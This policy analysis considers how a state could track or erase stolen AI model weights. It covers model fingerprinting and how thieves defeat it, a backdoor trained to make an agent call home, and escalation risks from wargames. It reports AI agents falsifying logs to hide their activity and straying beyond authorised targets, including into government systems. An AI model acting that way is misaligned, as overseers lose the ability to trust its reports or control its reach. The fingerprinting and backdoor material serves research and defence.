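Outsiders can't observe passive collection, and active collection leaves only ambiguous traces. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu describe two such traces, neither of which shows who was watching or what they learned. In March 2014, somebody briefly altered the control page of a hacking group called Crouching Yeti so that it loaded an invisible one-pixel image from an address in China. Whenever one of the hackers logged in, their computer would have fetched the image, revealing its own address. Kaspersky also found a backdoor on the main server of another group, NetTraveler. The group didn't need a backdoor to its own server, so another party had probably put it there.

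### Cozy Bear and the Georgian trap

The fullest public account of such access is de Volkskrant's 2018 article *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, which relies on six anonymous Dutch and American sources. In the summer of 2014, after weeks of preparation, hackers from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got into Cozy Bear's network in a Moscow university building. Cozy Bear is a Russian group that had been attacking governments and companies since 2010.

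The Dutch could follow what the hackers did on their computers and also got into a security camera in the corridor. They compared pictures of everyone who entered the room with pictures of known Russian spies. The AIVD concluded from these pictures that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, led the group.

That November the Dutch warned the Americans that the group was attacking the State Department. The Dutch had told them which servers the hackers were using, so American defenders could repeatedly cut the hackers' connections during a 24-hour struggle. The Russians apparently didn't realise that anybody was watching them.

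This is encouraging for tracking, since the Dutch learned both who the hackers were and what they were doing. But intelligence on a thief doesn't help much if nobody acts on it in time. The hackers still got into the White House's unclassified email, and the Dutch later watched the attack on the Democratic Party, in which the group took thousands of emails. Washington took months to understand what the Dutch warning about that attack meant.

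The access lasted between 1 and 2.5 years. de Volkskrant doesn't explain why it ended, but says that hackers often change their methods and that even a new firewall can cut off access. American officials had told reporters that a "western ally" had helped. The Dutch services were angry and became more cautious about sharing intelligence. A state that relies on an ally's access to track its stolen weights could lose that access through its own leaks.

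Cozy Bear was also a fairly small target, with about ten people usually at work in one room. A laboratory using a stolen model might have hundreds of staff and several sites, and would probably expect an intrusion.

In 2012 Georgia's computer emergency response team, CERT, identified a hacker by letting him steal a file that contained spying software. According to Dark Reading's *Georgia's CERT tricks alleged Russian hacker with phony file* (2012), the team was investigating a long espionage campaign against Georgian ministries and banks. It named the file "Georgian-Nato Agreement" and left it on one of its own computers. When the hacker took the file and opened it, the team gained control of his machine.

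The Georgian team found the hacker's city, internet provider and email address, watched him write new malware, and photographed him with his own camera. It published the photograph in its public report. A news story copied on an anonymous blog as *georgia outs russia based hackerwith* (2012) adds that he realised he had been found and disconnected his computer minutes after one of the pictures was taken. The source is weak, but the claim is plausible. Graham Cluley of the security firm Sophos thought the Russian authorities were unlikely to act against him, according to a blog post quoted by Dark Reading. The evidence tying him to the Russian state came from the Georgians' own report.

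### Can the weights report home?

The trap worked because the hacker opened a document on a computer connected to the internet. Model weights are harder to use this way because they are inert data, containing no instructions that would make a computer contact anyone. A thief can copy or run them for years without alerting the developer.

Unlike weights, code stored in the same file can run when somebody loads the file. For years, engineers commonly saved models in a Python format called pickle, which contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can include arbitrary commands. A developer could in principle add a command that contacts its own server and reveals the address of the thief's machine.

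Safer formats remove this route. The best known, safetensors, holds a short header with the name and shape of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, so software that loads the file has nothing to execute. A thief who received a pickle file could convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine, and would have good reason to, since security advice has long warned against loading pickle files from strangers. An air gap or a strict firewall would also stop the signal.

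A beacon might work better in a document stored beside the weights, such as a false guide to running the model. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu suggest that a fourth-party collector could plant callback beacons in stolen files on a hacker's server. But an engineer might read the guide on an office computer far from the cluster, or the hackers might open it before passing the model on. The beacon would then provide a useful lead but not the location of the weights.

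AI agents are a partial exception to the rule that stolen weights can't contact their developer. If the thief connects the model to a web browser, the model's output can make the browser visit a page. A developer could therefore train the model to visit a particular address in certain circumstances. This would be a backdoor, with the usual dangers to customers, and the thief's network logs would record the visit.

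### How a fingerprint works

A fingerprint doesn't have to send anything, because the developer goes looking for it. In a common design, it works like this:

1. The developer writes some secret prompts and chooses an unusual answer to each.
2. It trains the model to give those answers, then checks that the model still works normally on everything else.
3. It keeps the prompts secret and tests them on unrelated models, to see how often the answers turn up by chance.
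4. When it later finds a suspicious model, it enters the prompts and counts the matches.
5. If the count passes a threshold that it set in advance, it concludes that the suspicious model probably came from its own.

The secret phrase that Banerjee suggested is a fingerprint with a single prompt. Using several prompts makes a false match much less likely. Suppose there are ten, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the chosen answer to each. If the answers are independent, the chance that it gives all ten is:

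0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion

The developer can afford to be less strict, because later training may have destroyed some of the answers. There are 252 ways to choose five prompts out of ten, so the chance of at least five matches is about:

252 × 0.01⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 40 million

A looser rule can leave much less room for error. One published method, Chain & Hash, uses ten prompts and draws the answers from a list of 256, but requires only two matches. If an unrelated model picked answers from that list at random, the chance of two or more matches would be roughly:

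45 × (1 ÷ 256)² ≈ 0.0007, or one in 1,500

An investigator who tested 1,500 unrelated models would then expect about one false match. A real model has far more than 256 possible answers, so the true risk of a false match should be lower.

These calculations rely on a weak assumption, that the odd answers are independent of each other. Two companies may train on many of the same web pages, so if one odd answer is natural for both their models, another may be too. The developer can reduce this problem by testing its prompts on many other models first.

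If a state publicly accuses a rival, critics could also suspect that it chose the "secret" answers after querying the rival's model. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Bits to Beliefs* that the owner deposit a hash of the secret with a trusted timestamping service before releasing the model. The developer of a closed model would have to do this before the theft.

### Whether the mark survives

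A thief will probably modify the model, even if only to make it cheaper to run. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the changes that fingerprints are usually tested against: further training, compression, pruning (removing some of the weights), and merging with another model. Hong and colleagues ran these tests on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, comparing their own fingerprint, SimPrint, with earlier ones.

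SimPrint uses 192 ordinary questions, each with two reasonable answers. The developer edits the model so that it switches its answer to about half of them. The answers then spell out an eight-letter name when read in a secret order. They form a 24-symbol code with enough spare information that the investigator can recover the name even if any eight symbols are wrong.

The table gives the success rates for Llama3-8B. The merged model was half the marked model and half another one.

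| Fingerprint | Unmodified | After further training | After merging | Compressed to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | 88.2% | 83.9% | 0% | 88.2% |
| CTCC | 100% | 94.7% | 99% | 100% |
| SimPrint | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Results for the older methods depended heavily on the model. On Qwen3-8B, the same further training cut Instructional Fingerprinting's score from 100% to zero. SimPrint scored 100% throughout, even when the marked model made up only a fifth of the merged model.

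These results call for some caution because researchers tend to find that their own method works best. *iSeal* (2025) reports that its fingerprint can reach 100%, but Hong and colleagues measured only 10% on an unmodified Llama3-8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B. *KinGuard* (2026) also reports that its new fingerprint stayed near 100% after merging, while two older ones quickly disappeared. Researchers who have not developed a fingerprinting method should repeat these comparisons.

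Distillation is a harder test for fingerprints, since the new model learns only from the old one's answers. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues tested six fingerprints by training a new model on 1,000 answers from a marked one. Five failed every time, including Instructional Fingerprinting, Scalable Fingerprinting, CTCC and Chain & Hash. The sixth, the researchers' own PROSE, marks how the model phrases its conclusions on one subject, such as mathematics, and needs no odd prompts or answers.

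To check for PROSE, an investigator asks 100 ordinary maths questions and counts the conclusions with the secret structure. The researchers estimated that an unmarked model would produce it by chance at most 2.95% of the time, or about three times in 100. They then used a cautious statistical formula to keep the risk of a false match below one in 1,000:

2.95 + √(100 ÷ 2 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5, which they rounded up to 22

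A model therefore needs more than 22 matches to fail the check. The distilled model produced 57 matches when only 50 of its 1,000 training answers were about maths, and about 90 when more of them were. When none were, it passed as unmarked. A thief who knew the chosen subject could leave it out of the training answers, but few laboratories would want a model that had learned no maths.

A fingerprint this durable can't prove theft by itself, because a company could pick up the PROSE mark by distilling the developer's public service. A match would show only that the suspect model had learned from the original. The fingerprints that failed the distillation test are better evidence of theft because distillation is unlikely to pass them on. A developer could use one of each kind. Finding both would suggest that a thief had the weights, while finding only the durable mark would leave distillation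 as the likelier explanation.

### A thief who fights back

A thief may try to hide a fingerprint deliberately, in addition to any accidental damage from ordinary training and compression. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting methods against an attacker who has the weights, offers the model to the public and knows how the method works, but doesn't know the secret prompts. The attacker blocked every fingerprint check for eight of the methods, 94% of the checks for another and 65% for the last. The model remained nearly as useful to ordinary customers.

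SimPrint and PROSE are newer and were not among the ten. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of attackers who adapt to their method. Detection also depends on how much the thief knows. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), an attacker who had the secret prompts could escape detection completely, while one who knew only the general idea mostly failed. A developer whose weights have been stolen should therefore check whether the intruder also took the prompts.

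People have identified copied models in practice. Nasery and colleagues mention Llama3-V, a model released in 2024 without credit to the Chinese model it came from. Its makers withdrew it after outsiders queried it and recognised the original. In the same year, an anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be an internal model that a company had shared privately with early users. Both copies were public, so anyone could examine them.

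Outsiders can't enter prompts into a secret military deployment, and some methods need even more access than that. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a fingerprint meant for finding stolen models, but the investigator must see the probability the model gives to each word, which many public services hide. *SELF* (2025) compares the weights themselves, so the investigator needs the weights file. It still found a resemblance after training heavy enough to damage the model.

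Fingerprints are therefore most useful when the thief sells access to the model or publishes it. Against a state laboratory, they are useful only alongside an intrusion into its network. Operators already inside could compare a new model's weights with the originals to see whether the model was derived from them. They could also enter the secret prompts, though these would then appear in the laboratory's logs.

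### Why acting usually ends the watching

Watching works only while the thief doesn't know about it. Deleting or visibly corrupting the weights usually ends it, because the thief's engineers start looking for an intruder. Military planners call this trade-off intelligence gain and loss. They compare what an operation would achieve with what the state could learn by staying quiet.

The loss may go well beyond the stolen model. The same implant might be the victim state's best source on the laboratory's other work. If the agency has used similar software on other networks, the thief's engineers can study the implant they find and search those networks for others like it.

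Silent corruption conflicts less with watching, because the operators have to stay in the network anyway to learn whether the thief believes the false results. But each change they make gives an engineer another chance to notice something, so they take more risk than operators who only read.

Even watching without acting carries some risk. According to *King of the hill* (2020), hackers look for rivals on the machines they break into, and some state malware scans for them much as antivirus software would. A careless third party can also expose a careful watcher. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu recall a computer in the Middle East that held implants from six groups. Investigators who examined it discovered the Equation Group, a previously hidden group that many analysts link to the NSA. A laboratory with a stolen frontier model could easily attract several intelligence services, and if it caught the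 clumsiest of them, it might find the others too.

### Acting now or watching for a month

Suppose a foreign laboratory stole a newly released model a month ago, and the victim state has an implant that reveals three copies. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that these are the only ones, a 40% chance that there is one more and a 40% chance that there are two more. The operators have an 80% chance of erasing every copy within their reach. If they act today, the chance that no copy survives is:

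0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16%

If they wait a month, the hidden copies may come within reach, for instance when an engineer connects a backup drive. Say that each has an even chance of doing so. The chance that the operators can then reach all the existing copies is:

0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.5, or 50%

But the thief also has a month to find the implant, which might happen 25% of the time, and a month to put a new copy or a finished derivative somewhere safe, which might happen 30% of the time. If neither happens, the operators still need their 80% chance of erasing everything:

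0.5 × 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.21, or 21%

So waiting gives a slightly better chance of complete deletion. That favours watching if the state wants to remove the model completely and sees no sign that anybody will misuse it within the month.

The answer changes if the aim is to hold back a rival laboratory, because the stolen model loses value as it ages. If the laboratory would have matched the model by itself in six and a half months, complete deletion one month after the theft removes about 72% of the total benefit, and deletion after two months removes about 48%. The expected reduction is then:

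- acting now: 0.16 × 72% ≈ 11.5%
- waiting a month: 0.21 × 48% ≈ 10.1%

Acting now comes out slightly ahead. But if the implant had a 90% chance of going unnoticed for the month, instead of 75%, waiting would score 12.1% and lead again. All these inputs are invented, and small changes reverse the result, so a real planner shouldn't rely on the exact figures.

The calculations also leave out what the operators learn by waiting. After a month, they may have found a copy in a locked archive, know that deletion would fail, and be able to leave the implant in place. If they act today, there is an 84% chance that at least one copy survives, and they will probably no longer be able to track it.

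The least certain input is the number of hidden copies. A second source can help to estimate it, in the way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose an informant in the laboratory independently lists four copies, two of which are among the implant's three. The estimated total is:

3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6

The two sources have named five different copies between them, so there is probably about one more that neither has named. This estimate is likely too low, because a drive in the director's safe would be hard for either source to find.

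A state that chooses to watch should decide in advance what would make it act. Reasonable triggers include an attempt to sell the weights, preparations to publish them, or prompts about building a weapon. The operators would also need to have the deletion ready, because a buyer could have a complete copy within hours or days.

### Using the intelligence without touching the copy

The victim state can also use what it learns to protect itself and leave the thief's copy alone. The Dutch and Americans did this when they blocked Cozy Bear's servers. Schneier's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* describes a similar practice found in NSA documents. If the agency learns about an adversary's tools early enough, it can prepare "tailored countermeasures" that blunt them.

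The most useful intelligence from tracking stolen weights might be the thief's prompts. If the laboratory uses the model to find flaws in American software, the government can get those flaws repaired before anybody exploits them. If a training record shows how the weights left the developer, the developer can close that route before the next theft. Watching can reduce the harm from the theft, though it can't undo it, and the victim needs to find only the copy in use rather than every copy.

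Even repairing the flaws that the stolen model finds can reveal the government's access. If American companies repair a dozen obscure flaws within days of the model finding them, the laboratory's engineers may guess that somebody is reading their prompts. The government could disguise the source by releasing the repairs among many others, or by waiting until an independent researcher could plausibly have found the same flaws. While the government waits, the thief can still exploit them.

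## How the operation looks to the state that is hacked

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese AI laboratory finds unfamiliar software on a server that manages storage for a large computing cluster. An American agency put it there to watch a stolen model. The software has an administrator's permissions, so the agency could also use it to erase the model's files or disable the whole cluster. The engineer knows none of this and reports the discovery to the government, which must work out what the intruder wanted and how to respond.

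### What an investigator can observe

Investigators can rarely tell from an implant's files what its operators intended, so they have to infer it from what the implant has done, what it can access and which tools came with it.

| What investigators find | Watching the model | Erasing the model | Disabling the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied usage records | Fits | Fits, as preparation | Fits, as preparation |
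| A list of the stolen model's files and no others | Fits | Fits | Unlikely |
| Control of the backup system | Seldom needed | Fits | Fits |
| Access to power or cooling controls | Not needed | Not needed | Fits |
| No destructive tools | Fits | Possible, if the tools were to come later | Possible, if the tools were to come later |

A state that finds hackers have copied its records can't tell whether they are only spying or preparing an attack, because hackers usually study a system for months before they damage it. Finding no destructive tools doesn't rule out an attack, since the operators could send them shortly before using them. The most reassuring find would be a list that names only the stolen model's files, but it would reassure only investigators who know that the model is stolen.

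The age of the implant could mislead Chinese investigators. If the agency broke in early to prepare for a theft, the implant may be two years older than the stolen copy. The investigators would then have good reason to doubt American officials who later said they were only tracking their own property.

Researchers regard the difficulty of signalling intent as a general feature of cyber conflict, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) includes it in a long list of such features. According to an article in War on the Rocks, governments can't easily demonstrate a cyber capability to make a point, as they can with a missile test, because the other side would then fix the flaw it exploits.

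### From discovery to retaliation

The fear that a limited operation could start a wider conflict depends on four claims:

1. The hacked state finds the intrusion and identifies the intruder.
2. It can't tell whether the intruder meant to watch, to erase one model or to disable the cluster.
3. It therefore assumes the most harmful purpose.
4. It responds with more force than the intruder used.

A presentation from the Hoover Institution (2020) quotes a common definition of escalation, in which a conflict grows past a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. By that definition, deleting a stolen American model would be escalation if China's leaders thought it crossed such a threshold, even if American officials regarded it as a modest step.

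The hacked state will usually notice an intrusion that deletes the weights, but it may not notice one that only tracks them. Identifying the intruder is often harder than noticing the intrusion. In tabletop games described by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind a cyberattack. In one game, a security firm blamed the Russian government with high confidence, while another firm blamed independent activists. Some players were still willing to accuse Russia and start retaliating before they were certain.

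A laboratory that has stolen an American model and then loses only that model will have little doubt about who erased it. It would have little of the uncertainty that slowed the players down. If the laboratory finds an implant before anything is deleted, it will have more suspects, since several countries would want to spy on a leading AI laboratory.

A narrow deletion also makes the intruders' purpose clearer. If only the stolen files are gone and everything else still works, investigators can see that the intruders could have done more but didn't. But a state-backed company may have hidden the theft from its own government. It would then have a strong motive to report that foreign hackers had destroyed its best model, and the government would see an unprovoked attack on a leading national company.

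Whether governments assume the worst is partly a question of cost. Suppose that investigators start with a 10% suspicion that an implant is there for sabotage. They then find that it controls the backups, which they consider four times as likely for a saboteur as for a spy. The suspicion rises to:

0.1 × 4 ÷ (0.1 × 4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.31, or 31%

Spying is still a more likely explanation than sabotage. But if losing the cluster's data would do twenty times as much harm as taking the cluster offline for a week, disconnecting it makes sense whenever the probability of sabotage is above 5%. A government can therefore prepare for sabotage without concluding that it is happening. Retaliating on a 31% suspicion of sabotage would be reckless, but disconnecting its own machines threatens nobody.

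States often tolerate intrusions that could in principle be preparations for an attack. According to Lee's *Dark models* (2026), Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day into government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. People he met in Taiwan in July mentioned the figure without much alarm. He considers this industrial-scale espionage, even though the hackers don't switch anything off.

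The American response to Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group found in American infrastructure, is better evidence, because officials did assume the group was preparing for sabotage. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had removed the group's malware from hundreds of American routers, and officials publicly warned companies. Nothing public suggests that Washington retaliated by attacking Chinese infrastructure, though it might have done so secretly.

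### Does the target hit back harder?

Surveys also suggest restraint. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider presented Americans with cyber, conventional or nuclear attacks that had similar effects. People were considerably more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, a gap that stops a conflict from spreading from one kind of weapon to another.

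The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports a survey experiment with 800 people recruited online. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted a more aggressive, offensive response. In the related war games, players acting as China's leaders tended to wait, gather more intelligence and lobby diplomatically. But members of the public and game players don't bear a leader's responsibilities, and few of them know what Chinese officials think.

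Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied a more dangerous kind of intrusion, into the systems a government uses to control its nuclear weapons. Their war game divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country. An equally strong neighbour took over a disputed border region, then invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

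The researchers randomly gave some teams a secret hack that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, and told others that the neighbour had the same kind of hack against them. The remaining teams were in both situations or neither. The teams that learned of a hack against their own country were in roughly the position of a government that has found an unused implant in a vital system.

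| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used its hack, first crisis | Used its hack, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hack, and no known weakness | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| A hack and a weakness | 38% | about half the rate above | 92% | 11% |
| Only a weakness | 28% | none provided | none provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none provided | none provided | 0% |

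No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, the teams with only a weakness were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. Among their players, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the weakness made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. This counts against the idea that a state will lash out as soon as it learns that a rival could disable something vital.

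Some teams also responded dangerously by giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons or planning to automate the launch, so that the hack couldn't stop them from retaliating. One team would have told its commanders to fire if the neighbour successfully hacked the command system. A government that found an implant in an AI cluster might likewise give automatic defences more freedom to strike back, or copy the stolen model to more sites. Either would make the next operation harder and riskier.

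Teams that had a hack behaved more aggressively than teams threatened by one. Many thought hacking carried less risk of escalation than other options because it was covert. In the second crisis, a little over 30% of the teams without a hack still included one in their plans. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 relied on hacking, and 19 combined it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the greater danger is that the state with the hack becomes overconfident.

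For stolen weights, the equivalent risk would be that a government with deep access to a rival laboratory does more than it needs to. It might wipe the whole cluster, for example, when it only came to erase one model. American voters might not object. Sukin asked Americans to judge hypothetical military strikes that varied in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths, and they preferred cyberattacks to every other kind of weapon, even with the other features held constant.

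In the game, no live opponent reacted to the teams' decisions, and 71% of the players were American. The researchers deliberately made the hack more powerful than a real one would probably be. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 29 teams, so the 21% that used nuclear weapons was at most about six teams.

The hacked side may also have shown more restraint in the game than it would after an operation against an AI laboratory. Several players said they held back because they doubted their own nuclear weapons would work. An implant in an AI data centre doesn't disarm the country that finds it, so that country wouldn't have this reason for restraint.

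### Calm periods and crises

The restraint seen in surveys and games fits one reading of real events. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue that escalation is rare partly because cyber operations are secret and deniable, so a government isn't forced to respond in public and has time to calm down. Hackers' access is also useful for gathering intelligence, so leaders may prefer to keep it rather than use it for an attack. The Lonergans make an exception for operations that touch nuclear command systems, or conventional forces linked to them, because a state could mistake such an operation for preparation for a nuclear strike.

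In a 2020 article on what they called the "escalation inversion", Jason Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis accepted that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calm periods by giving governments an option short of force. But they argued that the effect can reverse in a serious crisis. Hacking depends on surprise, and access can disappear at any time, so a state that expects war has a reason to strike first.

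Both views fit most of the record, which consists largely of operations between countries that weren't about to fight. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* states that cyber conflict has escalated within cyberspace but not yet beyond it. The two views differ mainly on how reassuring that record is in a crisis. A president would be most tempted to erase a stolen model during a tense race for very powerful AI, when the record is least informative.

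### How far an AI data centre resembles these cases

No public study has tested how leaders react to an attack on an AI laboratory, so the evidence has to come from studies of other targets. A commercial AI cluster is more like a factory than a nuclear command centre, because losing it would be expensive but the country could still defend itself. This suggests that leaders would react less strongly than wargame players did to the threat against their nuclear weapons.

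This comparison stops working if leaders believe that AI will decide the balance of power. They might then value one cluster far above any factory. RAND found how much this belief matters when it ran its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players act as senior American officials during an AI crisis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

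*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for help. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, even though it would bypass the government's normal procedures. Others worried more about the safety of AI itself and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

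Players also disagreed about how much to risk stable relations with China. The exercise tested only American decisions, but Chinese leaders could reason the same way. If they believed a few months' lead would last decades, they might treat the loss of a model as a strategic defeat, whoever had trained it.

In Cyber Surprise, another scenario that Girven lists among RAND's exercises, players reportedly favoured acquiring or disrupting China's model. That would fit Schneider and colleagues' finding that players with a cyber option tend to want to use it. The preference shows what Americans might want to do to a Chinese model, but not how China would respond, and recommending an action in an exercise is very different from ordering it as president.

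*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a third scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which players face a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that no one controls. The players chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. If an AI agent carried out an intrusion, the hacked state might likewise not know whether a government had ordered the damage or the agent had gone beyond its orders.

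RAND has also run exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet under attack (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). This role is closer to the hacked state's position, but the attackers were criminals misusing an AI model, so the exercises don't test retaliation against another government. A useful next exercise would have experts on China play its leaders on the day after a stolen model disappears.

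Some strategists want to use fear of these operations to deter states from seeking AI dominance, since a state that tried could have its projects sabotaged by rivals. This idea is known as mutual assured AI malfunction.

### Harm beyond the stolen file

An operation carried out under a narrow order can still affect computers that have nothing to do with the theft. AI laboratories run many projects on the same computers, and cloud companies serve many customers on theirs. If the stolen model runs on 500 of a cluster's 10,000 chips, disabling the cluster also stops the work on the other 9,500. Some of that work may belong to a hospital or a university.

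Military customers are a more serious problem. If a Chinese air defence unit rented computing from the same company, an operation against the stolen model might also switch off some of the unit's software. Commanders could mistake this for the start of an air attack, even though the American operators only wanted to erase a commercial model. The Lonergans' exception would then apply, at least if the unit's systems were connected to nuclear forces.

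A Chinese laboratory that stole one American model may have trained ten others lawfully, and its researchers may keep all of them on the same storage. If operators couldn't tell which files were stolen and wiped everything, they would destroy far more than the laboratory had stolen. China's government would have a stronger complaint if the laboratory lost its own models, or its own contribution to a model derived from the stolen one, than if it lost only the stolen copy.

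A copy may also be in a country that had no part in the theft. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November 2026 the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from gaining remote access to advanced AI chips. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in other countries, where a laboratory could also run a stolen model.

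Secretly erasing that copy would mean hacking, for example, a Malaysian business because of something a Chinese company did. The business might know nothing about the stolen model, and its other customers could lose data. If the host government is friendly, the victim state could instead ask it to seize the machines, as Dutch police did with the ZServers computers. That would be slower, and somebody might warn the thief, but it would avoid an unexplained attack on a third country.

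### When AI agents carry out the operation

AI agents could make these mistakes more likely. Trump promised in his March 2026 cyber strategy to adopt AI agents for disrupting hostile networks as well as for defence, as Kraprayoon and Ee point out in *When AI runs the operations*. The US Army's cyber command is considering how much risk to accept from agents, according to Breaking Defense. Some threats may move so fast that the army lets agents make high-stakes decisions that only people make today.

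Agents have already left their assigned targets. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, nearly 700 agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute raised the problem of agents leaving their authorised targets.

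Lee describes an intrusion in Taiwan that security researchers consider the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. Up to eight agents worked for four days in July. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. It is unclear whether a person directed them there, but investigators in Taiwan would have found the move alarming either way.

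A small error rate matters more when a government uses many agents. Suppose it sends 200 to search for copies of a stolen model, and each has a 1% chance of entering a system outside its orders. If the agents behave independently, the chance that at least one strays is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

The 1% figure is invented, and agents running the same model may all make the same mistake at once, but a level of reliability that sounds good for one agent may be poor for a large operation. If one agent entered a military network, Chinese investigators would have evidence for the worst explanation of the whole operation. And if an agent had falsified its logs, the Americans might not know what it had done, so they couldn't honestly reassure anybody.

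Trump and Xi reportedly agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that AI should not be allowed to take major military actions autonomously. Mint bases this on remarks by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the administration's relations with China. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and they have not settled which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, so deleting a commercial model might not qualify.

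### Making the operation harder to misread

The state whose model was stolen could limit what its implant can do. For tracking, it could give the implant permission only to read the model's usage logs, and avoid the backup, power and cooling systems. Investigators who later found the implant would see software suited to spying and poorly suited to sabotage. However, if the operators later needed to delete the model, they might have to break into more systems first. A deletion tool could similarly be limited to deleting files that match the stolen ones, but it would miss compressed and retrained versions.

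An easier precaution is to set an expiry date, after which the implant removes itself or stops working even if it has lost contact with its operators. Stuxnet's code had such a date, 24 June 2012. An implant that will expire in two weeks looks less like something stored for a future war than one that can run for years does. But investigators can't know whether the operators would have renewed it, and tracking a stolen model may take many months. The date is more useful for preventing a forgotten implant from being discovered during a crisis five years later.

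The attacking state could explain a deletion in a private message, sent during the deletion or just afterwards. An earlier warning would give the laboratory time to hide a copy. The sender could list the erased files, state that the operators had touched nothing else and explain that an American developer had trained the model. Chinese officials could check the list against what was missing, but they couldn't rule out other implants, and they might suspect that the message was meant to keep them from looking.

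An attacker that sends such a message can no longer deny the operation to the hacked government, and the Lonergans consider deniability one reason that cyber conflicts stay limited. The message can still be kept out of the newspapers, so leaders don't have to respond to public anger. Whether it helps depends on what the target would otherwise think. If Chinese officials already knew who had deleted the model and feared more attacks, an explanation would probably do more good than silence. If they thought a disk had failed, the message would start an unnecessary dispute.

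By Healey and Jervis's argument, the safest precaution may be to avoid these operations during a military crisis, although this would rule out deletion at some of the times when a government most wants it. Even an implant placed earlier could be dangerous, because Chinese engineers might discover it during the crisis.

### The US-China incident channel

A message also needs a route that both governments trust. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments that describe much the same plan, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council keeps the usual term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*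 (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November.

The channel seems best suited to accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI accidentally shutting down a hospital. If an American agent strayed into a Chinese hospital's network while looking for stolen weights, a prompt warning could help the hospital and show that the damage was a mistake.

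The warning would also force American officials to admit that the agent was in China on purpose. They might delay while they discussed what to reveal, and a late or misleading message could make matters worse. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A secret deletion that goes wrong is a deliberate intrusion with accidental effects, so it doesn't fit easily into either category.

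The channel also needs staff and rules. Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones deserve an alert. He expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A state that reported the theft of its weights would be giving such information to the suspected thief.

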